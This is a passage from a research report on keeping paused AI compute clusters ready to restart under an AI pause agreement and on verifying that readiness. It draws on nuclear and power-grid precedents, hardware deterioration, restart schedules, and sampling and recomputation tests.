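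American specialists supervised the work in shifts of two to three weeks, according to PBS (2007), and the IAEA monitored the site. Radiation detectors from Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, tracked the removal of fuel remotely. Hecker was confident that these teams would know if North Korea started to reverse the steps. He could photograph the disabled equipment, but North Korea would not yet declare the places where it built weapons. It had let US specialists into a missile factory and given them samples of aluminium tubes to show that the tubes were not for enriching uranium. Its military was so unhappy about this that officials told Hecker nobody would get in again.

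In June 2008 North Korea blew up the cooling tower at Yongbyon in front of invited reporters and a US State Department official (PBS, 2008). The explosion probably added little to the restart time, since the tower was already an empty shell. The United States counted eight of 11 disablement steps as complete in February, and World Nuclear News' *Yongbyon cooling tower demolished* gives the same count for June.

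The agreement then broke down. North Korea expelled the American and IAEA teams in April 2009, announced within two weeks that it was reprocessing spent fuel again, and later said that it had finished by the end of August. It did not announce that it would restart the reactor until April 2013, and satellite images suggested that the reactor was running by the end of that August. Instead of rebuilding the cooling tower, engineers cooled the reactor with water from the nearby river.

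Hecker's estimates are hard to check because a restart time can be measured only if someone knows when the work began. The reactor was operating five months after North Korea announced the restart, slightly less than his minimum of six, but the country had already had four years to prepare without inspectors present. Counted from the inspectors' departure, the restart took more than four years, but North Korea may have chosen to wait for much of that time.

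The bigger failure was that the disablement and the estimate covered only the known plants. In 2008 North Korean officials denied having a uranium enrichment programme, which would give them a second route to a bomb. In November 2010 they showed Hecker a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, in a building that had once been part of the fuel plant.

### Readiness to resume nuclear testing

The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in September 1992 but kept the ability to resume. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, gave three lead times in its stockpile plan for fiscal year 2018. A simple test would take six to ten months if the government waived some requirements. A fully instrumented test of an existing weapon would take 24 to 36 months, and a test to develop a new capability would take 60 months. In 2003 Congress had ordered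 the agency to be able to test within 18 months of a decision, starting no later than October 2006, so the plan's lead times for the last two kinds of test were longer than the earlier requirement.

The agency maintains this readiness partly through subcritical experiments. Scientists use chemical explosives to compress plutonium underground in Nevada, but with too little material or compression to start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The experiments give staff practice in handling plutonium, running instruments and following the site's safety rules, but not in drilling a deep shaft for a nuclear device or containing a nuclear explosion.

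The lead times are therefore schedules that the agency and its laboratories worked out themselves. The government publishes the number of months but classifies weapon designs and much of what a test would measure. In the 25 years before the 2018 plan, the agency had not checked any of the schedules with an explosive test, and many of the people who had carried out full tests had retired.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped nuclear testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests by early November. The United States fired a small underground device on 15 September but did not begin its main series of atmospheric tests until 25 April 1962, so its first test came seven months before its full restart. The Soviet Union had been able to choose when to resume and prepare for it, as a cheater in an AI pause could.

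### Power plants in PJM

PJM runs the electricity grid and wholesale market in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C. Power plants in its capacity market earn money for being available, in addition to what they earn from selling electricity. Some of them run only on the few days when demand is very high, so PJM needs evidence that they would start.

Under the rules in force in 2022, the plant's owner chose when to take the test within a set season. To pass, the plant had to run at the full output its owner had promised, adjusted for the weather, for one or two hours, depending on its type. The owner sent the readings to PJM and could repeat a failed test. If the best result still fell short, the owner paid a daily charge on each missing megawatt, equal to the capacity price plus either 20 percent of that price or $20 per megawatt, whichever was larger. PJM treats data from individual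 plants as confidential and publishes totals.

A power plant can pass an honest test on a mild day and still be unable to run in a winter storm. During a storm on the morning of 24 December 2022, about 47,000 megawatts of generation, nearly a quarter of PJM's capacity, was unexpectedly unavailable. Equipment froze or broke, and many gas plants could not get fuel. In most cases PJM had less than an hour's warning.

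PJM charged about $1.8 billion in penalties to plants that failed to deliver power, and a settlement later cut that amount by roughly a third. These penalties were separate from the charge for failing a test and much larger, but they could not restore the missing power. PJM has since gained the authority to order tests itself, so owners no longer fully control when tests happen.

### What carries over to AI clusters

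The people who tested the ships and the PJM plants relied on them and were not rivals of the operators, and they mainly had to worry about operators who exaggerated their readiness. The remedies from shipping would probably also help when an AI company reports to its own government: one definition of "ready" for every operator, pay that does not fall when someone reports a fault, and activations on dates the operator does not choose.

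Activating many machines together matters even more for a cluster than for a fleet. If half the ships sail, they can carry roughly half the cargo, but a broken interconnect stops a whole cluster, and testing the servers separately would miss it. Separate tests can also hide a shortage of staff or spare parts, since the same 20 engineers could prepare one room after another. The 2019 exercise strained staff and supplies by activating 33 ships at once, and a restart test could do the same by restarting a large part of the cluster together.

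The 1961 tests suggest that getting some equipment running is a poor measure of a restart. The operator of a paused cluster might get a few racks running within hours but still need weeks to train at 90 percent of the cluster's former speed. PJM's experience shows that test conditions also matter. A cluster that restarts in April may fail in August, when its cooling system has to work harder.

Yongbyon is the closest precedent for an agreement that sets a minimum restart time, but its methods would work less well on computing hardware. An operator might replace confiscated network switches by buying more through another company, whereas North Korea could not buy 8,000 fuel rods on the open market. Even if the missing parts were hard to replace, engineers might find a way to restart without them, as North Korea's did without the cooling tower. The verifier would also have to look for undeclared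 clusters, the equivalent of Yongbyon's centrifuge hall.

Hecker also noted that North Korea could not maintain the equipment sealed under the Yongbyon agreement, so the plants became harder to restart the longer they stayed shut. During an earlier freeze, from 1994 to 2003, part of the fuel plant had decayed so badly that North Korea abandoned it. In an AI pause, strict rules against touching idle servers would make secret use less likely, but they could slowly destroy the ability to restart that the honest side was counting on.

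AI clusters differ most from these precedents in how quickly they become obsolete. The reserve ships are old, but a tank takes up about as much deck space as it did decades ago, and the fleet's target is fixed at 10.6 million square feet of cargo space. A cluster's value depends on how much compute everyone else has. If total compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, a cluster with 10 percent of the world's compute at the start of a two-year pause would have about 0.6 percent at the end. It could run at its full former speed in a test and still be too small to answer a breakout. A readiness claim for a long pause would therefore need a target that rises over time, or a limit on how much new hardware the other side can install.

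Readiness is easier to test for a computing cluster than for a nuclear test site, where nobody can partly detonate a warhead as a trial. An operator can switch on the cluster, give it harmless work and switch it off again.

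## What deteriorates in an idle cluster and how long a restart takes

AI chips have no moving parts, and a year in clean, dry air should do them little harm. The cooling system, batteries and software around them are more likely to deteriorate. Most failure figures from 2025 and 2026 come from clusters in daily use or restarting after short outages, so estimates for a cluster that has been off for a year are partly guesswork.

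### Damp air and condensation

Moisture helps dust and reactive gases corrode metal contacts, which then conduct badly. Condensation causes damage faster. If staff let warm, humid air into a cold building, water can settle on the circuit boards and short them when someone switches them on. To preserve a cluster, the operator has to run dehumidifiers all year and warm the equipment slowly before a restart.

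Lenovo's *Environmental specifications* for one liquid-cooled AI rack give an operating humidity of 20 to 80 percent, changing by less than 10 percent an hour. The rack can be stored at −40 to 70°C if its cooling channels hold pressurised nitrogen, but it must stay at 5°C or above if they hold deionised water. For a water-cooled server, Lenovo specifies 5 to 45°C when the server is switched off and −40 to 60°C when it is in shipping or storage. The wider range presumably assumes an empty cooling loop, so an operator who turns off the heating without draining the servers could ruin them in one cold night.

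### Coolant, pumps and seals

Many large clusters pump liquid through cold plates, which are metal blocks that sit on the chips and carry heat away. The usual liquid is PG25, a mixture of 25 percent propylene glycol and 75 percent water with anti-corrosion additives. *Consensus and confusion in liquid cooling maintenance* (Davis, 2026) finds that operators are converging on PG25 but broadly applicable guidance is probably still years away.

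Microbes may grow in coolant if its glycol concentration falls below about 25 percent, according to *Guidelines for Using Propylene Glycol-Based Heat Transfer Fluids in Liquid Cooled Racks*, a draft by Yaroch and Miller for the Open Compute Project, an industry group. They recommend testing the coolant every quarter. Draining the system leaves some liquid behind, which corrodes metal, so they advise filling empty racks with nitrogen. After the final flush of new pipes, crews have 24 hours to add coolant or seal the pipes under nitrogen.

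Leaving the equipment unattended with coolant inside is probably the worst choice. NVIDIA warns in the manual for one of its network switches that long storage with the coolant PG25 inside can damage internal connections. It limits storage to 45 days for switches being returned for repair. That limit doesn't apply to storage in general, but a year in storage would be about eight times as long. Switching on the equipment before the cooling system is completely full can also cause serious damage and void the warranty.

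Some cooling faults appear only after a restart seems to have succeeded. According to StorageReview's *ASHRAE TC 9.9 Flags Four Ways Direct-to-Chip Cooling Loops Go Wrong*, a committee of the engineering society ASHRAE warns that trapped air may not come out of the coolant until heavy computing heats the liquid, which can be weeks after start-up. The air damages pumps and weakens cooling, so a cluster could, for example, reach full speed on day 30 and start overheating on day 50.

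The building has its own water loop, which carries heat from the racks to chillers or cooling towers. When that water stands still, its chemical protection can fall by up to 100 percent, according to Ecolab's *Data Center Condenser Protection*. Ecolab sells water treatment and has an interest in overstating the risk, but the US military's *UFC 3-240-13FN* (2005) gives similar advice. It recommends pumping water through a standby chiller for at least 15 minutes a day, and following a full preservation procedure if the water will stand for weeks. Idle pumps can also seize, and rubber seals can dry out in an empty loop.

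Cooling rarely causes interruptions in a working cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) classified 678 interruptions to a training job on about 32,000 of Meta's chips. System cooling caused only two, while the chips' memory caused 155. But Meta had circulating coolant and engineers on site, and a cluster in cold storage may have neither.

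Heat also speeds up some corrosion. Chen reports in *The Complexities of Shipping Liquid Cooling AI Systems* that Meta found faster corrosion around the cold plates at higher coolant temperatures in long-term tests. Idle racks stay cooler than working ones, so heat should speed up their corrosion less.

### Optics, batteries and storage

The interconnect carries much of its traffic as light through glass fibres, and a speck of dust on the end of a fibre can weaken the signal. Staff who unplug a cable should cap both the cable and the socket. Even when the fibres are clean, link failures are frequent in a large network. An estimate in *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for clusters, assumes that each link to a switch lasts five years on average. With 100,000 chips, the first failure comes in less than half an hour. Under the same assumption, the example cluster's 16,000 chips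 would have a link failure about every 2.7 hours.

Backup batteries lose charge in storage, and a lead-acid battery left flat permanently loses capacity. Diesel for the generators ages and can grow microbes if water gets into the tank. Operators normally deal with both problems by keeping the batteries on charge and running the engines regularly. Each server also has a coin-sized battery that keeps its clock running. If that battery dies, the server may start up with the wrong date and reject valid security certificates.

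Solid-state drives store data as electric charge, which slowly leaks when the power is off. It leaks faster if the drive is worn or warm. A checkpoint therefore needs copies on more than one kind of medium, and someone has to read them from time to time to confirm they are intact.

### Stress at power-up

A chip and the board beneath it expand by different amounts as they warm, which strains the solder between them. Engineers often predict the life of these joints with the Coffin–Manson model, which *Thermal Cycling Reliability of Hybrid Pixel Sensor Modules* (2025) applies to parts of a particle detector. In this model, the number of heating cycles a joint survives depends on the strain per cycle raised to a power. With exponents typical of solder, halving the strain lets a joint survive four to five times as many cycles.

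A cold start puts the hardware through only one large temperature cycle. Training makes power and temperature jump repeatedly, and the currents concentrate heat at connectors and solder joints, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Chips that are switched off for a year avoid this stress. Powering up is probably most dangerous for joints that were already close to failing, and even monthly restart tests would add only 120 cycles over ten years.

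### What lapses without physical damage

Security certificates expire on a fixed date even if the machines are idle. Access to the storage keys may depend on a few people who have since left, and suppliers may stop issuing firmware or making parts for an old model. Warranties can also lapse if the operator neglects the equipment's environment. Lenovo, for example, requires customers to maintain the quality of that environment throughout the equipment's life. If the operator stops paying for its 20-megawatt grid connection, the utility might give the capacity to someone else.

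An operator who freezes every software version avoids new incompatibilities but restarts with a year of unrepaired security flaws. Updating everything may stop some machines from working. *Issue with some 2020 GPU Nodes on chip*, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, reports that some of the university's 2020 servers with GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip, failed to reboot properly after mandatory security updates.

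A checkpoint also depends on the program that wrote it, so the operator has to preserve that program and its supporting software. If the cluster restarts with fewer servers, engineers may have to divide the saved model among them differently.

Losing experienced staff could delay a restart more than any of this. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 servers that trained a language model in 2025. A storage bottleneck appeared when 60 servers worked together but not in trials with two to four, and people from five organisations had to diagnose it. At one stage, a data-loading fault made the job take more than eight hours to start. An operator whose engineers had left might have to solve such problems again.

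### Small fault rates and spares

Suppose each of the example cluster's 2,000 servers has a 99.9 percent chance of working when the operator switches it on. On average, two servers fail. The chance that all of them work is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 13.5 percent, so a job that needs all 2,000 probably can't start.

If spare servers are as reliable as the rest, two of them raise the chance of having 2,000 working servers to about 68 percent, and five raise it to 98 percent.

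The fault rate after a real shutdown is likely to be higher than one in a thousand. When Georgia Tech's computing centre suddenly lost power and its backup supply also failed, roughly 100 of 2,100 machines still needed manual work after staff had brought up the rest. In one cluster, 54 machines would not switch on remotely, according to the university's status posts, copied in IsDown's *Need to monitor Georgia Tech IT outages?*. Many may have needed only a reset. But if 5 percent of servers were unusable, the operator would need about 130 spares for a 99 percent chance of having 2,000 that work. Lablup's cluster had three spares for 60 training servers, a similar proportion.

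The operator of the example cluster has promised only 90 percent of its former speed. If speed is proportional to the number of servers, 1,800 are enough and the other 200 can serve as spares, provided the training software can run on a reduced cluster. Salpekar and colleagues have built a system in which one group of servers can drop out and restart while the others continue.

All these figures assume that servers fail independently. Servers in storage may well fail together, because one leaking roof or bad batch of coolant could damage a whole row, including any spares kept in it. Software can also make many servers fail together. Meta's engineers found a firmware bug that made solid-state drives stop accepting new data, and such a bug could affect every drive of that model.

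Some servers are also much less reliable than others. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the cases in which operators left a machine out of a job because it was faulty or slow, or as a precaution. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that machines with past faults were more likely to fail again even after repair, so they were excluded before large training runs. Fault records from before a shutdown are therefore worth keeping, because without them the operator might have to find the bad machines again. This can be slow. Meta's investigations of servers that produced wrong results without reporting an error took from several hours to several days.

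Spares also have to last beyond the first day. Meta's job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, which would mean four or five a day in the example cluster. Most of these don't put a server out of use, but *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, where many faults need repair by the supplier. If 2 percent of the 2,000 servers failed each month and no supplier would repair them, 130 spares would last about three months.

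### Restart time as a chain of tasks

A large computer can restart in a day or so when power, coolant and staff are all in place. LRZ, a German supercomputing centre, shut down all its high-performance systems on the morning of 16 October 2025 because of a power-supply problem. The first was running again after about nine hours and the last after about 30, according to LRZ's *Shut-Down of HPC systems due to power-supply issues!* (2025), though individual machines might still have needed attention. Recovery took longer at Michigan State University in August 2026, when some machines, mainly those with GPUs, were unavailable after maintenance. Staff finished returning them to service on 26 August, five days after the first notice in MSU ICER's *Nodes down* (2026).

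Starting the training job itself takes minutes. In Meta's tests, 16,000 chips needed 17 seconds to connect to one another, and 98,000 needed about 200 seconds. NVIDIA uses "restart time" to mean the time from launching a job until productive training begins. After a long shutdown, most of the delay comes before the job is launched.

Some restart tasks have to happen in a fixed order. HPE's *System Power On Procedures*, written for the company's supercomputers, instructs staff to start the management cabinet first. HPE's *Power On and Boot Compute and User Access Nodes* requires the network to be up and configured before staff boot the computing servers. Tasks that don't depend on each other can run in parallel, so a restart takes as long as the longest chain of dependent tasks, which project managers call the critical path.

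The example cluster is assumed to have 250 racks, each with eight liquid-cooled servers, all drained and filled with nitrogen. The network and storage are air-cooled, so they can start before the racks have coolant. The operator has kept its staff, its grid connection and enough spare parts. RDP's *Commissioning a Liquid-Cooled AI Rack*, a supplier's blog post, estimates that a careful crew needs one to three days to work on one rack's cooling loop. At two days a rack, 25 crews would finish all 250 racks in 20 days. The other durations are assumptions.

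| Task | Can start after | Days | Finished on day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Recall staff and inspect the site | the decision | 4 | 4 |
| B. Restore power and backup batteries | A | 5 | 9 |
| C. Restart pumps and flush the main pipes | B | 2 | 11 |
| D. Fill and leak-test the racks | C | 20 | 31 |
| E. Start management systems, network and storage | B | 3 | 12 |
| F. Update software, renew certificates, unlock data | E | 6 | 18 |
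| G. Switch on servers and replace faulty ones | D and F | 4 | 35 |
| H. Tune the whole cluster and load the checkpoint | G | 5 | 40 |

The longest sequence of restart tasks includes the cooling work and takes 40 days, ten more than the operator promised. Faster software work wouldn't help, because the software tasks already have 13 days to spare. Doubling the number of cooling crews to 50 cuts the total to 30 days, with no margin. Doubling them again, to 100, saves only three more days, because the software tasks then take the longest.

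With 25 crews, the restart takes 30 days if a crew needs one day per rack and 50 days if it needs three. The operator might save some time by testing servers as crews finish each row instead of waiting for the last rack.

A shortage of one part can delay a restart more than all of this. Suppose the inspection on day 4 shows that many of the servers' power supplies need replacing, and the supplier takes 60 days to deliver. The parts arrive on day 64, and the cluster restarts on day 73, after testing and tuning. Keeping spares on site would remove the 60-day wait. If the site had lost its staff or its grid connection, the delay could be even longer.

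### Comparing the three states

The comparison below assumes that electricity costs $80 per megawatt-hour and that the cluster draws 25 percent of its full 20 megawatts in powered idle, 5 percent in warm standby and 0.5 percent in cold storage.

| | Powered idle | Warm standby | Cold storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average power | 5 MW | 1 MW | 0.1 MW |
| Electricity per year | $3.5 million | $0.7 million | $0.07 million |
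| Upkeep | Repairs, coolant tests, software updates | Coolant tests, software updates | Humidity control, nitrogen and battery checks |
| Main wear | Fans, pumps and power supplies | Pumps; faults in the servers stay hidden | Seals, batteries and any standing water |
| Restart time | Minutes to 5 days | About 9 days | 30 to 40 days |

The nine days for warm standby cover only tasks G and H, because the power, cooling and software are already running. A cluster in powered idle could start a job within minutes, but it might need up to five days, the length of task H, to regain 90 percent of its former speed, unless the operator regularly practises at full scale.

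The electricity to keep the servers powered but idle costs less than 1 percent of their $600 million price each year, assuming $300,000 a server. Forty specialists at $250,000 each would cost $10 million a year, nearly three times as much as the electricity. An operator that switches everything off and lets its engineers go therefore saves more on salaries than on electricity, but losing the engineers probably also delays a restart more than switching off the servers does.

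A mixed approach, with coolant circulating through the racks and the servers off, may be better value than any of the pure states. Solenis, another water-treatment company, argues that circulating water through idle cooling equipment can cost very little compared with the damage it prevents. In the example, the mixed approach would remove tasks C and D from the chain and shorten the restart to 27 days without extra crews.

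The best choice also changes as a pause goes on. In Gan's model, an agreement can allow a restart to take up to about 52 days at month 12, but only six days at month 18. By that standard, the 40-day restart from cold storage is fast enough at month 12, but even warm standby is too slow by month 18.

### Working hardware that is no longer worth restarting

A cluster that passes every test can still be a poor use of its site. *Resiliency Requirements for AI training Deployments* (O'Neil, 2025) reports that data-centre managers at an Uptime Institute roundtable said expensive AI servers may lose value sooner than their owners' accounts assume. Whether an old cluster is worth restarting depends largely on whether chips or electricity are scarcer.

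If new chips are scarce, old ones stay useful for a long time. At full load, the example cluster would use about $14 million of electricity a year. Suppose newer servers could do the same work on a quarter of the power but cost $150 million. They would save $10.5 million a year and take about 14 years to pay for themselves, so the operator would do better to restart the old ones. A pause that banned new chips would also keep old ones useful, because operators couldn't buy anything better.

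If electricity is scarce, newer servers could make better use of the old servers' grid connection. NVIDIA lists a heat output equivalent to about 14.3 kilowatts for its eight-chip DGX B200 server, so 20 megawatts would run about 1,400 of them instead of 2,000 older machines. The new servers would get more training done if each did at least 1.43 times the work of an old one.

Replacing a cluster's machines can be slow even when new ones are available. In O'Neil's example, a hall built for 400 racks at 10 kilowatts each could take only 100 racks at 40 kilowatts. A new generation of servers may also need different cooling and power equipment, which could take far longer than 30 days to install. An operator might therefore keep an outdated cluster ready in case a rival breaks out of the pause, even if it would have no commercial reason to restart it.

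## Testing readiness without running a frontier training job

The 40-day schedule for the example cluster is a forecast, and the most direct way to check it is to run some of the machines. Cloud companies test servers every day before customers use them, because one bad machine can waste hours of computing time, according to *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports on-demand deep health checks* (2026) from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. A verifier could use most of these tests, but they are designed for operators who want to find faults, so the verifier would have to account for the possibility that an operator is hiding some.

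### How operators bring servers into service

Engineers start with power-on checks. Each server boots, tests itself and lists the chips it can find. Google Cloud, for example, gives customers a short job that makes two servers list all 16 of their chips, each with a unique identifier. These checks find dead servers and missing chips, but a chip can appear on the list and still overheat, run slowly or make arithmetic errors.

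The next step is to run diagnostics on the chips and their memory. NVIDIA's *DCGM Diagnostics* describes four levels of testing for its chips. On a server with eight Hopper-generation chips, the shortest takes under 2.5 seconds and checks only the software. The second takes up to 10.5 minutes and adds the memory and the links between chips. The third takes up to 35 minutes and adds heavy computation, and the longest can take 2.25 hours. NVIDIA's *Diagnostic Plugins* includes a test that rapidly changes the current through a chip to expose an unstable power supply, which could be useful after a year in storage.

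These diagnostics run inside the server's installed software, and NVIDIA warns that a failure may therefore come from the cooling, the power supply or a missing software library instead of the chip. This makes faults harder for a repair crew to trace, but such failures still matter in a readiness test because a restart needs all of those things to work. The bigger drawback for a verifier is that the operator controls the software that reports the result.

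Some faults appear only after the chips have been hot for a while. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, tests every idle server for 20 to 30 minutes at the start of each hour, according to its *HPC Verification*. The test runs the chips at full load for about 20 minutes to find cooling faults. It also times common calculations and checks for silent data corruption, meaning wrong results that trigger no alert. Twenty minutes should be enough to expose a blocked cold plate, but not air that comes out of the coolant weeks later.

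Engineers then test communication between chips, usually with an operation called all-reduce. Every chip contributes a list of numbers and receives the totals, much as chips combine their results in each step of training. AWS's *Deep health checks* allows 45 to 90 minutes for the chip diagnostics, two to five minutes for each server's network equipment and five to 15 minutes for all-reduce across several servers. In an example log from AWS, a server fails because it reaches a bandwidth of 30 when the minimum is 80. The server might well have passed every chip diagnostic. The all-reduce test doesn't use storage or the training program, so it misses faults in both.

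A short reference training job tests the cluster's components together. AWS offers a small one and a larger one built on Megatron, an open-source program for training language models. For Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, an older AWS check runs a training workload and verifies its numerical output. Jobs like these can expose incompatible software, but a job on a few servers misses problems that appear only at larger scale, such as the storage bottleneck in Lablup's cluster.

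### From health check to restart test

A verifier could combine these checks into a restart test. The procedure below is an inference from cloud companies' practices and from proposals for verifying AI compute. There seems to be no published trial of anything like it on a paused cluster.

1. Before the shutdown, the operator runs the reference job at several scales while the verifier watches, which gives a baseline speed.
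2. On a date the operator doesn't know in advance, as in the navy's no-notice activations, the verifier draws servers at random from an agreed inventory. The clock starts.
3. The operator powers up those servers before a deadline and records every part it replaces.
4. The verifier supplies a public training program and a fresh random number. The program uses the number to generate both the starting model and the training data.
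5. The servers run the diagnostics, then sustained load, then the reference job for an hour or two. They publish a fingerprint of the model after every step.
6. The verifier compares the speed with the baseline and recalculates some of the steps.
7. The operator erases what the test left behind and shuts the servers down. The verifier checks the power readings and restores any seals.

Because the random number is new, the operator can't calculate the answers beforehand or reuse answers from an earlier test. Random data also makes the job harmless, because the model has nothing to learn and is useless afterwards, even though the chips do much the same arithmetic as in real training. The program should be simple, since some modern models send different data to different chips, and random data might spread the work in an unusual way.

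An operator who ran the reference job inefficiently before the shutdown would set a baseline that is easy to match later, so the verifier should also compare the baseline with the manufacturer's figures and with results from similar clusters.

### How many servers to draw

Suppose a share p of the servers is dead. The chance that one random draw picks a working server is 1 − p, and the chance that n draws all do so is (1 − p)ⁿ. The verifier wants this to be no more than 5 percent, so that it finds at least one dead server with 95 percent probability:

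(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

If 5 percent of the servers are dead, n must be at least 58.4, so the verifier draws 59 servers. These need roughly 0.6 megawatts in total, at about 10 kilowatts each. The verifier needs to draw 29 servers if 10 percent are dead and 299 if 1 percent are dead.

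The formula doesn't include the size of the cluster because it allows the verifier to draw the same server twice. This makes little difference for small samples. Without repeats, the verifier would need 58 draws from the example cluster's 2,000 servers instead of 59. The gap is much larger when faults are rare. To find at least one of two dead servers, the formula gives 2,995 draws, which is more than the number of servers in the cluster. Even without repeats, the verifier would need 1,553 draws, so sampling is a poor way to show that nearly every server works.

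But the operator promised only 90 percent of former speed, for which 1,800 servers should be enough. If the verifier draws 29 servers and rejects the claim when any of them is dead, it will usually catch a cluster with 10 percent dead. It will also reject a cluster with 5 percent dead about 77 percent of the time, even though that cluster can reach the promised speed. A fairer rule needs a larger sample and allows some failures. If the verifier draws 240 servers and accepts up to 16 dead ones, a cluster with 10 percent dead passes about 4 percent of the time and a cluster with 5 percent dead passes about 92 percent of the time.

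Testing a random sample takes longer when servers are in cold storage, because a crew needs about two days to fill the cooling loop of one eight-server rack. A random sample of 59 servers would be spread across about 53 of the 250 racks, so 25 crews would need at least four days before all 59 could start. With the same cooling work, the verifier could instead pick 53 racks at random and test all 424 servers in them. The extra servers add less evidence than their number suggests, because servers in the same rack may well fail together. If they do, the formula has to count racks instead of servers.

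### Why working servers don't prove a working network

A sample of 59 servers contains 1,711 pairs that could exchange data, less than 0.1 percent of the almost two million pairs in the whole cluster. The switches in the middle of the network would carry only about 3 percent of their normal traffic, so congestion that would cripple a full training run might never appear. An operator who had sold most of the switches could connect the chosen servers with the few that remained.

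Alternatively, the verifier could test a different twelfth of the cluster each month, so that every server is tested within a year. This gives good evidence about the servers, but the cluster never runs as a whole, and the operator could move the same spare parts from one group to the next. Checking the restart time and speed that the operator promised requires a full-scale test.

| | Partial test | Rotating test | Full-scale test |
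|---|---|---|---|
| Servers running together | 59 | 167 each month | 2,000 |
| Power | 0.6 MW | 1.7 MW | 20 MW |
| Best evidence of | The share of servers that work | The condition of every server at some point in the year | The speed and restart time of the cluster |
| Main gap | Network, storage and staff at full scale | The same, and parts moved between groups | Faults that take weeks to appear |
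| Computing in a 24-hour test, as a share of a 90-day run on the whole cluster | 0.03% | 0.09% | 1.1% |

For a full-scale test of a cluster in cold storage, crews would spend weeks filling the racks with coolant, then more time draining them and refilling them with nitrogen. A rival would also dislike the test because it would end with the cluster fully operational, and the operator could then refuse to switch it off.

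Engineers could partly test the network on its own by powering up the air-cooled switches and checking the links between them, without filling any racks with coolant. This would reveal missing switches and dirty fibres but not congestion. A reasonable compromise might be to test the links every few months, test a random sample of racks, and run the whole cluster at most once a year.

### Prepared and substituted machines

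To save money, an operator could maintain half the servers and neglect the rest. Testing 59 servers chosen at random would almost certainly catch this if nobody can move the machines, since the chance that all 59 come from the maintained half is less than one in 10¹⁷. To pass, the operator would have to move working servers into the chosen racks after the draw. If the verifier can't prevent that, a passed test proves only that the operator has 59 working servers. A rotating test has the same weakness, because the operator could use the same 167 working servers to pass every month.

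If the servers are already on, a tight deadline makes them harder to swap before a test. CoreWeave allows about 35 minutes to check one idle server on request, which leaves little time to replace it unnoticed. In cold storage, the two days spent filling a rack leave plenty of time for a swap, so the verifier would need inspectors in the hall, seals on the racks or cameras from the moment it selects the servers. It could also select a second group while the first is still running, so that the operator has fewer places to get replacements.

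Verifiers could compare the chip identifiers in a job like Google Cloud's with the inventory. The operator's software could report false identifiers, but a signed device identity is harder to fake. Workers may also reveal a swap, since replacing dozens of servers in a hurry takes a crew who would know about it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective for a wide range of claims.

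An operator could also leave the chosen servers in place and do the work somewhere else. The random number and the fingerprints are tiny, so they could be sent to a working cluster and back over almost any connection. The obvious defence is to isolate the servers from outside networks. The verifier can also ask timed questions about what is in a server's memory at that moment. Light in a fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so an answer that arrives within one millisecond of the question can't have come from a machine more than about 100 kilometres away.

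### Recalculating part of the work

In a restart test, the verifier can pick training steps at random, ask for the state of the model before each one and repeat the calculation. This works because the verifier fixes the starting state and the data, so the steps can have only one correct result, apart from rounding. If the operator faked 5 percent of the steps, the same sampling formula gives 59 checks a 95 percent probability of finding at least one. Repeating a whole training run and comparing the final models is a poor check because, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honest runs from different random starts end with different models, both valid.

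Checking training steps by repeating them need not take much equipment. If a step keeps 16,000 chips busy for ten seconds, one eight-chip server of equal efficiency could repeat it in about five and a half hours, given enough memory. Ten such servers could check 59 steps in a day and a half. *Verde* (2025) reduces the work further when two computers report different results for the same job. A referee finds the point where their results first differ and repeats only the computation at that point.

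Rounding makes it harder to compare results across machines. Chips round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. According to Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), even repeated runs on the same chip can differ. The verifier can either force the machines to produce identical results or accept small differences.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small language model whose every training step can be reproduced bit for bit on other hardware, including ordinary processors and consumer graphics chips. Its core matrix calculations ran several times slower than a standard version. A job that slow can't show whether a cluster has regained its former speed, so a verifier might use a repeatable job to check the arithmetic and an ordinary one to check the timing.

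The overhead may be lower if the verifier has the same kind of hardware. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exact repeats of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, when the two machines matched. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports exact predictions of the inference outputs of four types of NVIDIA chip, without slowing the chips down. To make these predictions, the verifier has to know the hardware, the software versions, the model's weights, how the chips divide the work and how many requests they process at once. In a restart test, the verifier could set most of these itself.

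*OVIG* (2026) considers exact repeats hard to achieve on mixed, heavily optimised hardware, so it accepts differences up to a measured limit. Higher precision narrows these differences. In inference experiments, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that 32-bit numbers made errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. *ReplayAudit* objects that any tolerance lets a cheater build up small changes to a model. This objection is serious when somebody will use the model, but it should matter much less in a restart test, where the model is useless from the start.

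Inference is easier to check than training. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Hagemann and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that detected every altered model, prompt or precision setting in its experiments, with no false alarms. Checking the inference was up to 100 times faster than running it originally. A verifier could use inference as the reference workload for single servers, but inference would barely exercise the interconnect.

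Most of these experiments were run in a laboratory, on machines whose operators were not trying to cheat. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot in which devices on the network cables record the traffic of a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips so that other machines can recalculate the outputs. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the pilot but gives no measurements. It also describes a testbed run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes both failures and successes. Those results will probably be better evidence of how well verification works against a hostile operator than any figure above.

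### When a test becomes training

Recalculation can prove that the servers did the agreed work, but not that they did nothing else. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* observes that once owners are allowed to use their chips at all, secret training also becomes a concern.

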